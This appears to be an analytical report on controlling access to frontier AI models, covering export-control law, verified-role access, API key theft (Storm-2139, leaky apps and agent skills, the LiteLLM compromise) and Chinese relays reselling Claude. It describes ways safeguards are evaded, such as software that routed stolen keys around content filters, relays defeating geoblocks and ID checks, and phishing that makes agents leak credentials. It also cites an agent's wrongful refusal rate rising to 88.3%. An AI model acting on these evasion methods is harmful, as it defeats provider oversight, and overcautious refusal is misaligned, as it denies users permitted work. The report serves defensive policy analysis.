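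Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the government's legal framework at least plausible and distinguished three things the government might be controlling. The model's weights fit the rules best, because whoever has them has the technology. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only the company's foreign staff. Particular answers from the model might also count as technology, since the rules define it as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack could be such information. The case for controlling all use of the model, whatever the user asked, was the weakest.

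Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. A user sees the model's answers but not its weights, source code or design. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay counters that the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished software program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

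Two objections to the November rule on remote access to chips also apply here. First, Commerce had long advised that remote use is not an export, in three opinions that the law firm Mayer Brown cites in a Mondaq article. Second, Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act to change that. The November rule at least applies partly to shipments of hardware, while the June letter involved no shipment.

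The letter's breadth is a separate problem. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but required a licence for foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide restriction.

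Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the process that the law requires before the government controls an emerging technology. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked whether freely available models had the same abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, testified in July that other departments had not conducted a review and did not need to. According to S&P Global, he added that companies now knew the government had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not cooperate voluntarily.

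No court has decided the question in this case. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). If a future court agrees with Commerce, a broker that gives a foreign customer a key to a controlled model might itself be exporting, and would need to know each customer's status before issuing the key. If a court disagrees, Congress would have to pass a new law before Commerce could demand this.

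### Access according to a verified role

Citizenship is a crude guide to what someone will do with a model, since most foreigners are harmless and some Americans are criminals. Several researchers had already proposed that providers decide access by a person's work instead. Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, called this "differential access" in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). They describe three approaches for capabilities of increasing risk: promoting wide access, managing access by vetting users, and denying access by default. Even under the strictest approach, they would give some defenders priority access to help them prepare for attackers who obtain similar tools.

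Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes giving only verified users answers to dual-use questions, such as how a particular flaw works. Someone repairing the flaw and someone about to exploit it may ask in identical words, so a filter based only on wording will refuse some honest users and help some dishonest ones. The paper offers a framework rather than a tested system.

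With access keys, such a scheme could work in four steps:

1. An outside body checks that a person works in, say, hospital network security, and issues a signed credential.
2. The broker checks the credential and adds the matching category of requests to the scope of the person's key.
3. A classifier labels each request by category.
4. The gateway forwards a sensitive request only if the key covers its category.

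An outside accreditor matters because a broker would struggle to judge whether a small hospital's security officer is genuine, while a professional association may already know. OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of US public bodies, including schools and utilities. The pilot provides training and assistance rather than accreditation, but an organisation like this could plausibly vouch for its members. It would have to withdraw a credential promptly when someone changed jobs, and brokers would need some way to penalise an accreditor that approved anyone who paid.

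Verification could let a provider answer more honest requests. As a hypothetical example, suppose a classifier flags 10,000 requests in a day, of which 50 are malicious. A provider that blocks them all refuses 9,950 honest requests. Suppose also that 80% of the honest requests come from people with a credential, and that 10% of the malicious ones come from people who obtained one dishonestly. If the provider answers flagged requests from people with credentials, it answers 7,960 honest requests and five malicious ones. That is worthwhile if the worst outcome is a defaced website, but possibly a terrible choice if it is a power cut. The scheme therefore needs stricter tiers for the most dangerous abilities, as Daybreak has with Red.

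The problem of fairness concerns the remaining 1,990 honest requests, which come from people without a recognised employer or the time to apply, such as volunteers who maintain free software or independent researchers in poorer countries. Glasswing's launch partners were mostly very large American companies. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources. It lets individuals apply for Blue but not Red, so a freelance tester normally can't get the specialised models that a competitor at a large firm can use.

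When a government helps choose the users, politics may also influence the list. The Trump administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models when it issued the June order. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued earlier that month for giving the government power to block dangerous models, but with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. European officials and other US allies complained to Semafor about depending on decisions in Washington. An accreditor with published criteria and an appeals process would partly address this complaint, though foreign applicants would still want to know which country's accreditors were recognised.

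Others object that the restrictions achieve too little to justify their drawbacks. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, as with goods that inspectors can track by serial number. This seems too strong for a model that runs only on its owner's servers, since Anthropic disabled Fable 5 worldwide within hours. The objection is stronger when similar abilities are available elsewhere. If a weaker model can detect the same flaw, as Anthropic found in June, an attacker can use that model, while an honest security team may lose days applying for permission.

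Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is concerned that once regulators care about how people use a model, its suppliers have to monitor users and judge their intentions, even though they profit from having more users. If an outside body accredited users, the supplier would no longer have to judge a person's role, but it would still have to notice when an accredited user began attacking systems they had no permission to test.

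## Theft of keys from customers and brokers

An attacker can avoid a provider's customer checks by stealing a key from someone who has already passed them. Microsoft accuses a group it calls Storm-2139 of doing this to customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. The group allegedly resold the access, much as a broker would, but using only stolen keys.

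### The case against Storm-2139

According to Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025), Azure OpenAI customers had to meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria and give their accurate name, location and contact details. Filters checked prompts and images for prohibited content, and other software looked for patterns of abuse. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content. It concluded that the keys had been stolen from several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

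Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) attributes the thefts to credentials that customers had exposed in public sources. For example, developers sometimes leave keys in code they publish. In the complaint, however, Microsoft acknowledges that it doesn't know how the defendants got all of the keys.

Microsoft divides the group into creators, who wrote the software; providers, who adapted it and supplied it to others, often at several prices; and users. The software used stolen keys to send users' requests to Azure and helped users get around the content filters. Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

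Three of the users apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's rules, and a content filter can't catch a thief who makes only permitted content. Microsoft's investigation began with prohibited content, so a group that only wanted to generate text without paying might have escaped notice for longer.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures* lists claims under computer-fraud, copyright, trademark and racketeering law. The judge allowed Microsoft to seize a website that it considered instrumental to the scheme, according to a 10 January 2025 entry in Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

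On 27 February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It dropped its claims against a person in Illinois because a criminal case might follow, but kept the right to sue again. It was also preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad. No judgment appears to be public, so Microsoft's account of what the defendants did remains an allegation.

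The seizure alarmed the group. Some members published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, and suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame one another. One email described a relay with more than 3,500 users, but its author was accusing others and may have exaggerated. Microsoft presents the reaction as evidence of deterrence, though frightened members could still carry on under other names. The lawsuit came almost five months after Microsoft discovered the misuse, whereas a provider can revoke a key within moments of learning that it is stolen.

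### What a different key would have changed

The stolen Azure keys were bearer keys, each a string of 52 random characters. Microsoft advised customers to regenerate their keys regularly, which suggests that the keys otherwise worked indefinitely. They were also not limited to one task. Microsoft already offered a login system that issues tokens instead, and recommended it for serious use, but keys were the default on most Azure services, so customers who made no choice got the weaker option.

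If the keys had expired after an hour, most of those left in published code would have been useless by the time anyone found them, and the group could not have built up a stock to resell. Expiry would have helped much less against a thief who could renew the keys from inside a customer's systems.

A narrower scope would have stopped the image generation in some cases. A company that used Azure only to summarise documents could have had a key limited to text models. A thief could not have used that key to generate images, but could still have used it to generate text. Tying each key to a device would have made copied keys useless to the group.

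None of these measures distinguishes a thief's requests from the customer's, so the provider attributes them to the customer until someone notices the theft. Microsoft emails customers when it confirms abuse and usually lets them explain, so a victim may learn of a theft from an accusation of misconduct. A few trusted customers have full control over their content filters, and a key stolen from one of them could be especially useful to a group like Storm-2139.

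Published figures for victims' losses are rough. Sysdig, a security company, estimated in 2024 that one organisation could lose more than $46,000 a day to thieves using its keys. This is a potential loss, not a bill that anyone paid. *Mind your key* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) still cited the estimate. Microsoft put its own loss at more than $5,000, but that is the minimum for its computer-fraud claim, so it indicates little about the total.

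At $46,000 a day, a thief could spend about $1,900 before a one-hour key expired, but would use up a key's $500 budget in 16 minutes.

### Keys that leak from apps and agents

Gao and colleagues tested how often iPhone apps expose access to AI models. They found 5,619 apps in the US App Store in October 2025, sampled 1,092 and kept the 444 that were free to try and had working AI features. Testers sent each app a prompt from a phone whose traffic the researchers could decrypt. The researchers then tested each captured credential with a minimal request.

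Of the 444 apps, 282 (64%) exposed credentials or an open route to a model, and the researchers confirmed that 146 of these were fully exploitable. An attacker can install the app and inspect its traffic on their own phone, without breaking into anyone else's. An earlier poster by Gao, Wang and Zhang (2026) reported leaks in only 25.6% of tested apps, so the rate may depend heavily on which apps researchers test and what they count as a leak.

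Only 19% of the leaking apps sent an ordinary API key in readable form. Another 48% leaked a signed token, and 33% used a server that accepted requests without any authentication. So most of these developers had put their own server between the app and the model, as a broker would, but the server didn't properly check who was using it. Some tokens had no expiry date, others lasted up to 100 years, and some servers accepted tokens that had already expired. To find out whether keys are short-lived, an auditor would have to send an expired one and see whether the server rejects it.

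About a third of the apps tried to prevent interception. The most common single defence failed 81% of the time, while combinations failed 7% of the time. Three months after Gao and colleagues warned the developers, 28% of the vulnerable apps showed evidence of a fix. Developers whose servers require no key have to add authentication to the server, and usually to the app as well, because they have no key to revoke.

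AI agents create more places for a key to leak. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 "skills" on one marketplace, which are add-ons that combine written instructions with code, and found that 520 (3.1%) leaked credentials. In tests, 466 of the 520 leaks were exploitable. The study covered every kind of credential, including database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, so the 3.1% figure is not specific to model keys.

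Malicious authors wrote 83 of the 520 skills, and the rest leaked keys through carelessness. Most of the careless leaks came from messages printed for debugging. Agent software passes printed text back to the model, so a key in such a message becomes part of the conversation and can reappear later.

Developers fixed 91.6% of the cases in which they had written a credential directly into a skill's code. However, other people had already copied some of those skills, and more than 50 independent copies still contained the old credentials. Deleting a key from a file doesn't disable it, but revoking the key or having it expire would disable every copy at once, even if the developer didn't know the copies existed.

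An attacker can also trick an agent into revealing a credential. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested agents on phishing messages, which imitate a trustworthy sender or website. When a user had directed the agent to log in, the models leaked credentials in 19.9% to 76.7% of cases. They leaked less when working autonomously but also refused more legitimate tasks, so caution alone is a poor defence. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, while its wrongful refusal rate rose from 6.6% to 88.3%.

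*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) proposes keeping the key out of the model's text. A separate program, called a vault, holds the key and makes the authorised request on the agent's behalf. The agent can't reveal a key it has never received, though an attacker might still persuade it to send a harmful request through the vault. The vault is in effect a small gateway, and like larger gateways it becomes a target because it holds keys.

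### Gateways as targets

A gateway's upstream keys are worth more to a thief than any one customer's access key. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, the gateway software described earlier, to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. In its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM said it believed the attack originated from Trivy, a security scanner it used when preparing releases.

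Trend Micro, a security company, found that the malicious code stole cloud credentials, keys for logging in to servers, and secrets from Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers. It advised anyone who had updated LiteLLM on or after that date to assume their keys were stolen and replace them. A victim could therefore lose control of much more than its access to AI models. The attack came to light because a mistake in the code crashed some infected machines, and it could have lasted much longer if the attackers had been more careful.

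Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert for the English health service, reports that PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, three hours after the upload. A company that updated at noon UTC would be safe on LiteLLM's timeline but not on NHS Digital's, so replacing its keys would be wise.

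Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged version were unaffected, because it uses fixed versions of its components instead of fetching the latest ones. LiteLLM paused new releases and checked its previous ones. It later reported no signs of compromise in the last 20 versions, a finding that an outside firm, Veria Labs, had reviewed.

Attackers can also exploit ordinary mistakes in a gateway's code. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a LiteLLM flaw, disclosed in April, in the code that verifies access keys. The flaw could expose the credentials that a gateway manages even if its operator is honest. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a different LiteLLM flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit, according to the security company Brandefense. A fix was available, but operators had to install it.

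Attackers are now looking for gateways specifically. Wiz, a cloud-security company, ran decoy AI servers for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM and similar software, including attempts to extract credentials from running systems (eSecurity Planet, *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*, September 2026). Decoys can measure attackers' interest, but not how many real gateways they get into.

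At least one real server was compromised in June. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes how the security company Darktrace detected an AWS server called "LiteLLM-Proxy" mining cryptocurrency. The server also had access to models on Amazon Bedrock, but the intruders may not have realised this, since mining is a common way to profit from any hacked computer. An executive at another security firm told SiliconANGLE (2026) that an exposed gateway of this kind is "a control point for AI operations".

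### Weighing many small thefts against one large one

A broker needs a much more powerful key of its own, but it spares its customers from holding a provider's key. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1,000 firms each hold a provider's key with $1,000 left to spend, and that thieves steal 3% of the keys each year. The 30 thefts cost up to $30,000. If the firms instead hold a broker's keys capped at $100 each, the same 30 thefts cost up to $3,000.

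But a thief might be able to spend $1 million with the broker's upstream key. On average, the broker saves money only if the chance of that key being stolen is below 2.7% a year, since 2.7% of $1 million equals the $27,000 saved. Even then, a year in which the key is stolen is far worse than one with 30 small thefts, and every customer may lose service while the broker replaces the key. If the provider itself offered $100 caps, the firms could get the saving without the added risk.

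A thief with the broker's upstream key, unlike one with a customer's key, can also bypass the gateway by sending requests directly to the provider. The broker's caps, identity checks and scope restrictions then don't apply. The provider attributes the requests to the broker, whose normal traffic comes from many unrelated customers and may hide a moderate theft. For a model with dangerous capabilities, bypassing these controls undetected could matter more than the financial loss.

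Brokers have one advantage over customers in protecting their key. A customer may send requests from hundreds of laptops, but a broker usually sends them from a few servers with stable network addresses, so the provider can reject requests that use the upstream key from any other address. A thief would then have to work from inside the broker's servers, where the broker is more likely to notice.

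The main protections each leave a gap.

| Protection | What it helps against | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | Old copies in code, logs and add-ons | The login or program that obtains new keys |
| Narrow scope and a low cap | Large bills and access to unneeded models | Harmful use within the scope and cap |
| Tying the key to a device or address | Copies used elsewhere | An intruder on the approved machine |
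| A vault for agents | Keys appearing in conversations | Harmful requests through the vault, and the vault itself |
| Fixed software versions | New malicious releases | Known flaws, if the operator is slow to update |
| Separate upstream keys for groups of customers | The loss of a single key | All the keys, if one gateway stores them |

If an intruder controls the gateway, the provider's limit on the upstream key still works, because the provider enforces it on its own machines. The limit has to be fairly close to the broker's normal use. If a broker normally spends $30,000 a day and the provider sets the limit at $40,000, the intruder can add $10,000 a day before requests fail. At a limit of $300,000, the intruder could add $270,000. A tight limit will sometimes interrupt honest customers on a busy day, so the broker needs a quick way to have it raised, and the provider has to make sure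 an intruder can't use it.

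## The resale market for Claude access in China

Only part of the unauthorised trade in model access relies on theft. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but resellers there offer it through accounts they opened for the purpose or bought from willing owners, so there is often no victim to report a stolen key. Their customers include students, academics and programmers, who typically pay 10 to 30% of Anthropic's official price.

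Much of the public information about this market comes from Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, who investigated it for ChinaTalk in 2026. She relied partly on informal conversations and Chinese developers' public writing, so some of her claims are better supported than others.

### Suppliers, relays and customers

Chinese developers call a relay a "transfer station". Its server is outside China and forwards customers' requests to Anthropic through a pool of accounts. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and don't need a foreign credit card or a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location.

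The relay depends on several kinds of supplier. Account merchants open or acquire accounts in bulk, and other businesses provide the foreign phone numbers and payment cards the accounts need. A few engineers study Anthropic's software to learn when its detection methods have changed. The relay itself mostly replaces accounts and spreads requests among those that remain. It sells to individual developers, to companies, and to smaller resellers who buy wholesale and repackage the access for consumers.

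The sellers make little effort to hide. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman 2026) describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where about six tenants spend their days selling access to American models. China requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment, which relays generally don't do, but Qian found that small relays escape punishment. Larger ones run a greater risk, which may be one reason the trade consists of so many small businesses.

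Almost nobody runs the whole chain, according to Qian, so removing one link does little. If Anthropic bans a relay's accounts, the relay buys more from the merchants. If the relay closes, its suppliers and customers can move to another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* also notes that these networks have no single point of failure. Qian says a new relay can be running within hours, though she gives no measurements. To do lasting damage, a provider would need to remove something that is hard to replace, perhaps a verified identity, which costs more than a phone number.

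There is strong evidence that the market exists and operates openly, but weaker evidence about who uses it and how much. Qian writes in her notes that her description of the customers comes from informal conversations. A WIRED report, *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, also describes account sales and relays. WIRED interviewed engineers and academics in China who preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Neither source estimates the number of users. Qian points out that Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026. Chinese traffic passing through Singapore could explain this, but so could the country's many software companies.

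### How Anthropic's controls tightened

Anthropic's oldest control is to block regions where it doesn't offer its services. The block depends mainly on where a request appears to come from. Users in China responded by using VPNs. A relay makes the block largely ineffective because its server is in a permitted country.

Merchants began to supply the phone numbers, cards and billing addresses that Anthropic requires at sign-up. These requirements made it harder for someone in China to open an account alone, but a merchant who learns how to meet them can use that knowledge to open hundreds of accounts.

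The September 2025 rule restricted access based on a company's direct or indirect ownership, not only its location. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group lost access even if all its staff and servers were in Singapore. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explained that Chinese companies had been using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries, and that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

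The rule works best against companies that buy under their own names, because a company that buys from a relay never has to tell Anthropic who owns it. Anthropic adopted the rule voluntarily, but its competitors OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supply the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*).

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. The Free Press Journal reported that users could be asked when they tried to use certain advanced features or during a routine platform check, and that an outside company, Persona, compared the face with the ID. Users who can't complete the verification may lose their accounts. Many users objected on privacy grounds, and some said they were leaving.

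According to Qian, some suppliers respond by using AI to forge documents and imitate faces. Others recruit people in poorer countries to pass the check in person, a claim she bases on informal conversations and desk research. There is a precedent in Worldcoin, which scans people's irises to prove that they are human. Dealers obtained scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for less than $30 each. A recruited person can pass even a perfect check, because the document is genuine, the face matches, and only the later use of the account is dishonest.

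The checks may also have missed many relays at first. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reported that the privacy policy of July 2026 applied them to consumer plans but not to business or API customers. If so, they could have stopped resellers from sharing consumer subscriptions but not relays from buying API access. Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification*, now also includes a procedure for verifying organisations. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) listed signs of unauthorised resale as a reason to demand identification. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most honest customers from having to identify themselves, but Anthropic has to detect the resale first.

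In June 2026, two months after the ID checks began, Anthropic released Fable 5. According to the WIRED report, Chinese social media immediately filled with posts from people who had tried it. So the combined controls hadn't kept determined users from a new model for even a few days.

### Where the discount comes from

A relay that paid Anthropic's official price and charged 10 to 30% of it would lose money on every request. Chinese developers explain the discount with the phrase "one fish, three meals". The relay profits from cheap access, from giving customers less than they paid for, and from selling records of their conversations. These practices differ in who pays for them and how seriously they break the law.

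| Source of the low price | Who bears the cost | Legal character |
|---|---|---|
| Unused quota, or one subscription shared among several people | The provider | Usually a breach of its terms |
| Corporate or educational discounts passed on to outsiders | The provider | A breach of terms, and possibly fraud if the reseller lied to qualify |
| Free credits collected through many accounts | The provider | Likely fraud if the accounts use false identities |
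| Stolen cards, stolen keys and reversed payments | Cardholders, banks, key owners and the provider | Crime in most cases |
| A cheaper model or an inflated token count | The relay's customer | Deception of the customer |
| Sale of conversation logs | The customer, and anyone the logs mention | A possible breach of privacy or confidentiality |

Access that someone has paid for but doesn't need is the closest thing to a lawful supply. The owner may break a contract by selling it, but doesn't deceive anyone about who opened the account. Qian also calls bulk registration for free credits relatively "innocent", which seems generous when the accounts depend on false details. She could not establish what share of the supply comes from stolen cards.

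A separate investigation by Matt Lenhard found many of the same sources. According to a summary by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, these sources include free trials, stolen cards, and chargebacks, in which a buyer uses a service and then has the bank reverse the payment. Some resellers also route requests through companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots, so those companies pay for the answers. These findings support Qian's list of methods but don't show how much each contributes.

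Customers may save less than the advertised price suggests. A relay can send a request to a weaker model and label the answer as coming from the expensive one, and researchers have confirmed this practice by testing relays. Customers may also pay for more tokens. Providers normally charge much less for text that a model has recently processed, such as the earlier part of a long conversation, but a relay that keeps switching accounts loses this saving. If a customer pays 14% of the official price per token but uses twice as many tokens, the real price is 28% of the official one. An outsider can't easily tell whether a relay wastes tokens deliberately.

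Conversation logs could be valuable because developers can use the real programming problems and working solutions in them to train another model. Several Chinese developers said that relays attract customers with cheap tokens and make their profit from the logs. Qian treated the claim that relays systematically sell logs as unverified.

Anthropic has since claimed that the Chinese AI company SenseTime bought transcripts of users' exchanges with Claude from outside vendors, and that another, MiniMax, ran a relay through a shell company that hid its involvement. If this is right, a market for logs does exist. However, Anthropic competes with these companies and has not published the underlying records. Even if the claims are true, a few buyers would not be enough to show that log sales pay for most relays' discounts.

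### The arithmetic of one yuan per dollar

Relays commonly charge one yuan for usage that would cost one dollar at Anthropic's official rate. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is about 14 cents, a discount of 86%. To break even on the tokens alone, the relay has to obtain them at that discount or a larger one.

One way to resell access below API prices is to split a flat-rate subscription among several customers. Anthropic's Max plan costs $200 a month, and a heavy user can get usage worth far more than that at API prices. If the plan allowed $2,000 of usage, a reseller could give ten customers $200 of usage each and charge each of them 200 yuan, or about $29. The reseller would collect about $286 and keep about $86 after paying for the plan.

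A provider can afford to charge a flat price partly because many subscribers don't use their full allowance. A reseller benefits from using all of it, so it sets hourly quotas that keep usage high without letting one customer exhaust the plan. If the ten customers together used only half the allowance, the reseller would collect $143 and lose money.

The effect of Anthropic's controls depends on how much an account costs and how long it survives:

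**break-even price = cost of the account ÷ usage obtained before it closes**

In the cases below, a purchased identity costs $30, slightly more than the iris scans did. The subscription gives the same $2,000 of usage, spread evenly over a month, and a banned reseller gets no refund.

| Account | Cost | Usage obtained | Break-even price per dollar of usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription, no identity check | $200 | $2,000 | $0.10 |
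| Subscription with a purchased identity | $230 | $2,000 | $0.12 |
| The same, banned after ten days | $230 | $667 | $0.35 |
| The same, banned after three days | $230 | $200 | $1.15 |
| API account with $5 of free credit and a purchased identity | $30 | $5 | $6.00 |

An identity check would make it pointless to collect $5 credits, provided that each identity could open only one account. It would hardly affect a shared subscription that lasted the month, where faster detection matters much more. A ban after ten days would raise the reseller's break-even price to about 2.4 yuan per dollar of usage, which is still a 65% discount. Anthropic would have to ban the account within about three and a half days to eliminate the discount.

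Anthropic could also reduce the allowance. If the plan allowed only $1,000 of usage, even a reseller with no identity costs would pay 20 cents per dollar of usage and would lose money selling it at one yuan. This would work even if Anthropic never found out who was sharing, but it would also reduce what honest, heavy users get from the plan.

### What a relay hides from Anthropic

When a suspicious request comes through a relay, Anthropic usually has nobody to ask who sent it.

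Anthropic investigated one account and found that it was a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory. The proposed research could help someone weaken such a virus or make it more dangerous. Anthropic's filters let the conversation through because they target more clearly dangerous requests.

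Anthropic concluded from this and similar cases that it can't judge such requests by their wording and has to know which institution is asking, but a relay removes that information.

Banning an account also doesn't ban the person responsible. If Anthropic closes the relay's account because of one customer, all of the relay's customers lose that account, but the relay can move them to another the same day. Anthropic can't add the offender to a list of banned users because it doesn't know their name.

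Anthropic also uses a system called Clio to look for patterns across many conversations, and once used it to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam. Qian expects such a system to work less well when a relay mixes requests from unrelated customers and spreads each customer's work over several accounts. That is plausible, but she cites no test of this.

However, she goes too far in claiming that the relay operator rather than the provider controls "inference". Unless the relay has substituted another model, Claude still runs on servers that Anthropic or a cloud partner controls, and filters can still block a dangerous prompt whoever wrote it. The relay mainly defeats controls that depend on a user's identity or history.

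Investigators can sometimes identify a relay's customer from the content of the requests. Anthropic traced a network of more than 20 fake dating apps to a studio in China that bought access through relays. Over two weeks in April 2026, the studio used Claude to impersonate more than 4,700 people in conversations with at least 25,000 users. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, including those of its employees. The tracing worked because the studio sent millions of messages for one recognisable business, whereas a person who sends a few dangerous questions through a relay leaves much less evidence.

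### Resellers outside the Chinese market

The trade extends beyond China. In August 2026, Okta, a US company that sells login software, reported in *Free tokens for sale* that more than half a dozen services were advertised on underground forums and messaging platforms. It found that the English-language offers were generally smaller than the Chinese ones.

One service charged 5 to 15% of the official price per token. It explained on its website that it pooled cloud accounts that came with $100 of free credit. A mistake in its software revealed 872 active users, and a similar mistake at a second service showed fewer than 1,000. These figures are more credible than advertised figures because the operators did not intend to publish them.

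The second service claimed to use credits meant for start-ups. Anthropic offers eligible start-ups $25,000 to $100,000, and Google offers up to $350,000. One $100,000 grant supplies as much usage as 20,000 accounts with $5 of credit each. Providers could therefore cut off a lot of cheap supply by having staff review a fairly small number of large applications, without asking ordinary customers for more documents.

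Okta also found more than 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for free trials at an AI video company, from 251 network addresses. Its article dates the attempts from June 2023 to July 2026, but Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* places them all in one month of this year, which would mean about 3,500 attempts a day instead of fewer than 100. Many of the sign-ups probably came from China, so this case is weaker evidence of demand elsewhere than the two English-language services are.

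Many potential customers of the English-language services could presumably buy from Anthropic directly, so the existence of these services suggests that free credits and uneven prices would support some resale even without a regional ban. In China, the ban adds customers who would use a relay even at full price.

Okta recommends replacing permanent keys with short-lived tokens and requiring a passkey at sign-up. A passkey is a login secret stored on a device, which Okta describes as impossible to share or create in bulk. Okta has seen no passkeys in the sign-up fraud it tracks, possibly because few services require them and fraudsters can choose services that don't. Okta sells the products it recommends. Short-lived tokens would do little to stop a relay that controls the underlying account and can renew them.

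### Legal action against resellers

Dagher, Xiao and Feldman call the sales illegal and argue that the US government already has the tools to pursue the sellers. How well existing law applies to a reseller depends on what that reseller has done.

The legal case is strongest against those who use stolen keys or cards. Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139 is one example, and prosecutors could treat stolen cards and false credit applications as ordinary fraud. A reseller who paid for a subscription and divided it among friends has mainly broken a contract. The provider can close the account, but suing over a $200 plan would cost far more than it recovered.

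Export law could cover the sale itself, however the reseller obtained the account, but that depends on whether remote use of a model counts as an export, which is unsettled. OpenAI and Google's sales to the Singapore units of Chinese groups suggest that US law doesn't generally prohibit supplying Chinese-owned companies. Even if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, the Commerce Department would still have to decide which models to control.

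Even a clear law would be hard to enforce against an office in Beijing. Chinese authorities could close unregistered relays, but Qian thinks they have little interest in stopping their own developers from using better models. US officials can more easily reach the parts of the trade outside China, such as foreign payment cards, hosting companies and the cloud accounts that hold free credits.

Private companies can act there too. Okta reported one of the English-language services to Cloudflare, which helped deliver the service's website. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the main site but, as of 16 July, had declined to act against the address that handled customers' requests.

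### Whether blocking mainly creates a market

Qian argues that blocking rarely stops determined users but makes access more expensive, which creates a profitable business for anyone who can lower the price. China's internet censorship created such a business for VPN sellers, and identity checks created one for people who trade in false documents. She is also concerned about harm to outsiders, since a criminal who buys someone's face scan to open a Claude account can use it again to open a bank account, and the person scanned may be blamed.

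Her history of the controls fits this argument, because a new kind of supplier appeared after each one. But it doesn't show how many people would have used Claude if Anthropic had never blocked China. That number is probably much larger than the number who use relays, since many people who would sign up for an ordinary account won't trust a relay with their work.

Chinese customers often pay far less for Claude than Americans do, so blocking hasn't simply made it more expensive. The discount comes from free credits, shared subscriptions, fraud and possibly log sales. Lifting the ban wouldn't end these practices. If Anthropic stopped them, customers blocked by the ban would still be willing to pay more for access. Anthropic has to deal with both the sources of the discount and the demand from blocked customers, and stricter identity checks address only part of each.

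The main reply to Qian is that a control can be worthwhile without stopping everyone. Okta argues this about passkeys. It admits they won't stop a determined person but expects them to make mass registration unprofitable. Relay customers already face risks not reflected in the price, such as getting a weaker model, losing service in the middle of a project or having their code sold to a competitor. A company with valuable secrets has good reason to avoid these risks, even if a student may accept them.

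Some evidence suggests that the pressure affects larger users. In November 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* reported that the US government and American AI companies were clamping down on methods that Chinese model developers had long relied on. But the new chip rule took effect that same month, so the effect of tighter model access is hard to separate from that of losing chips.

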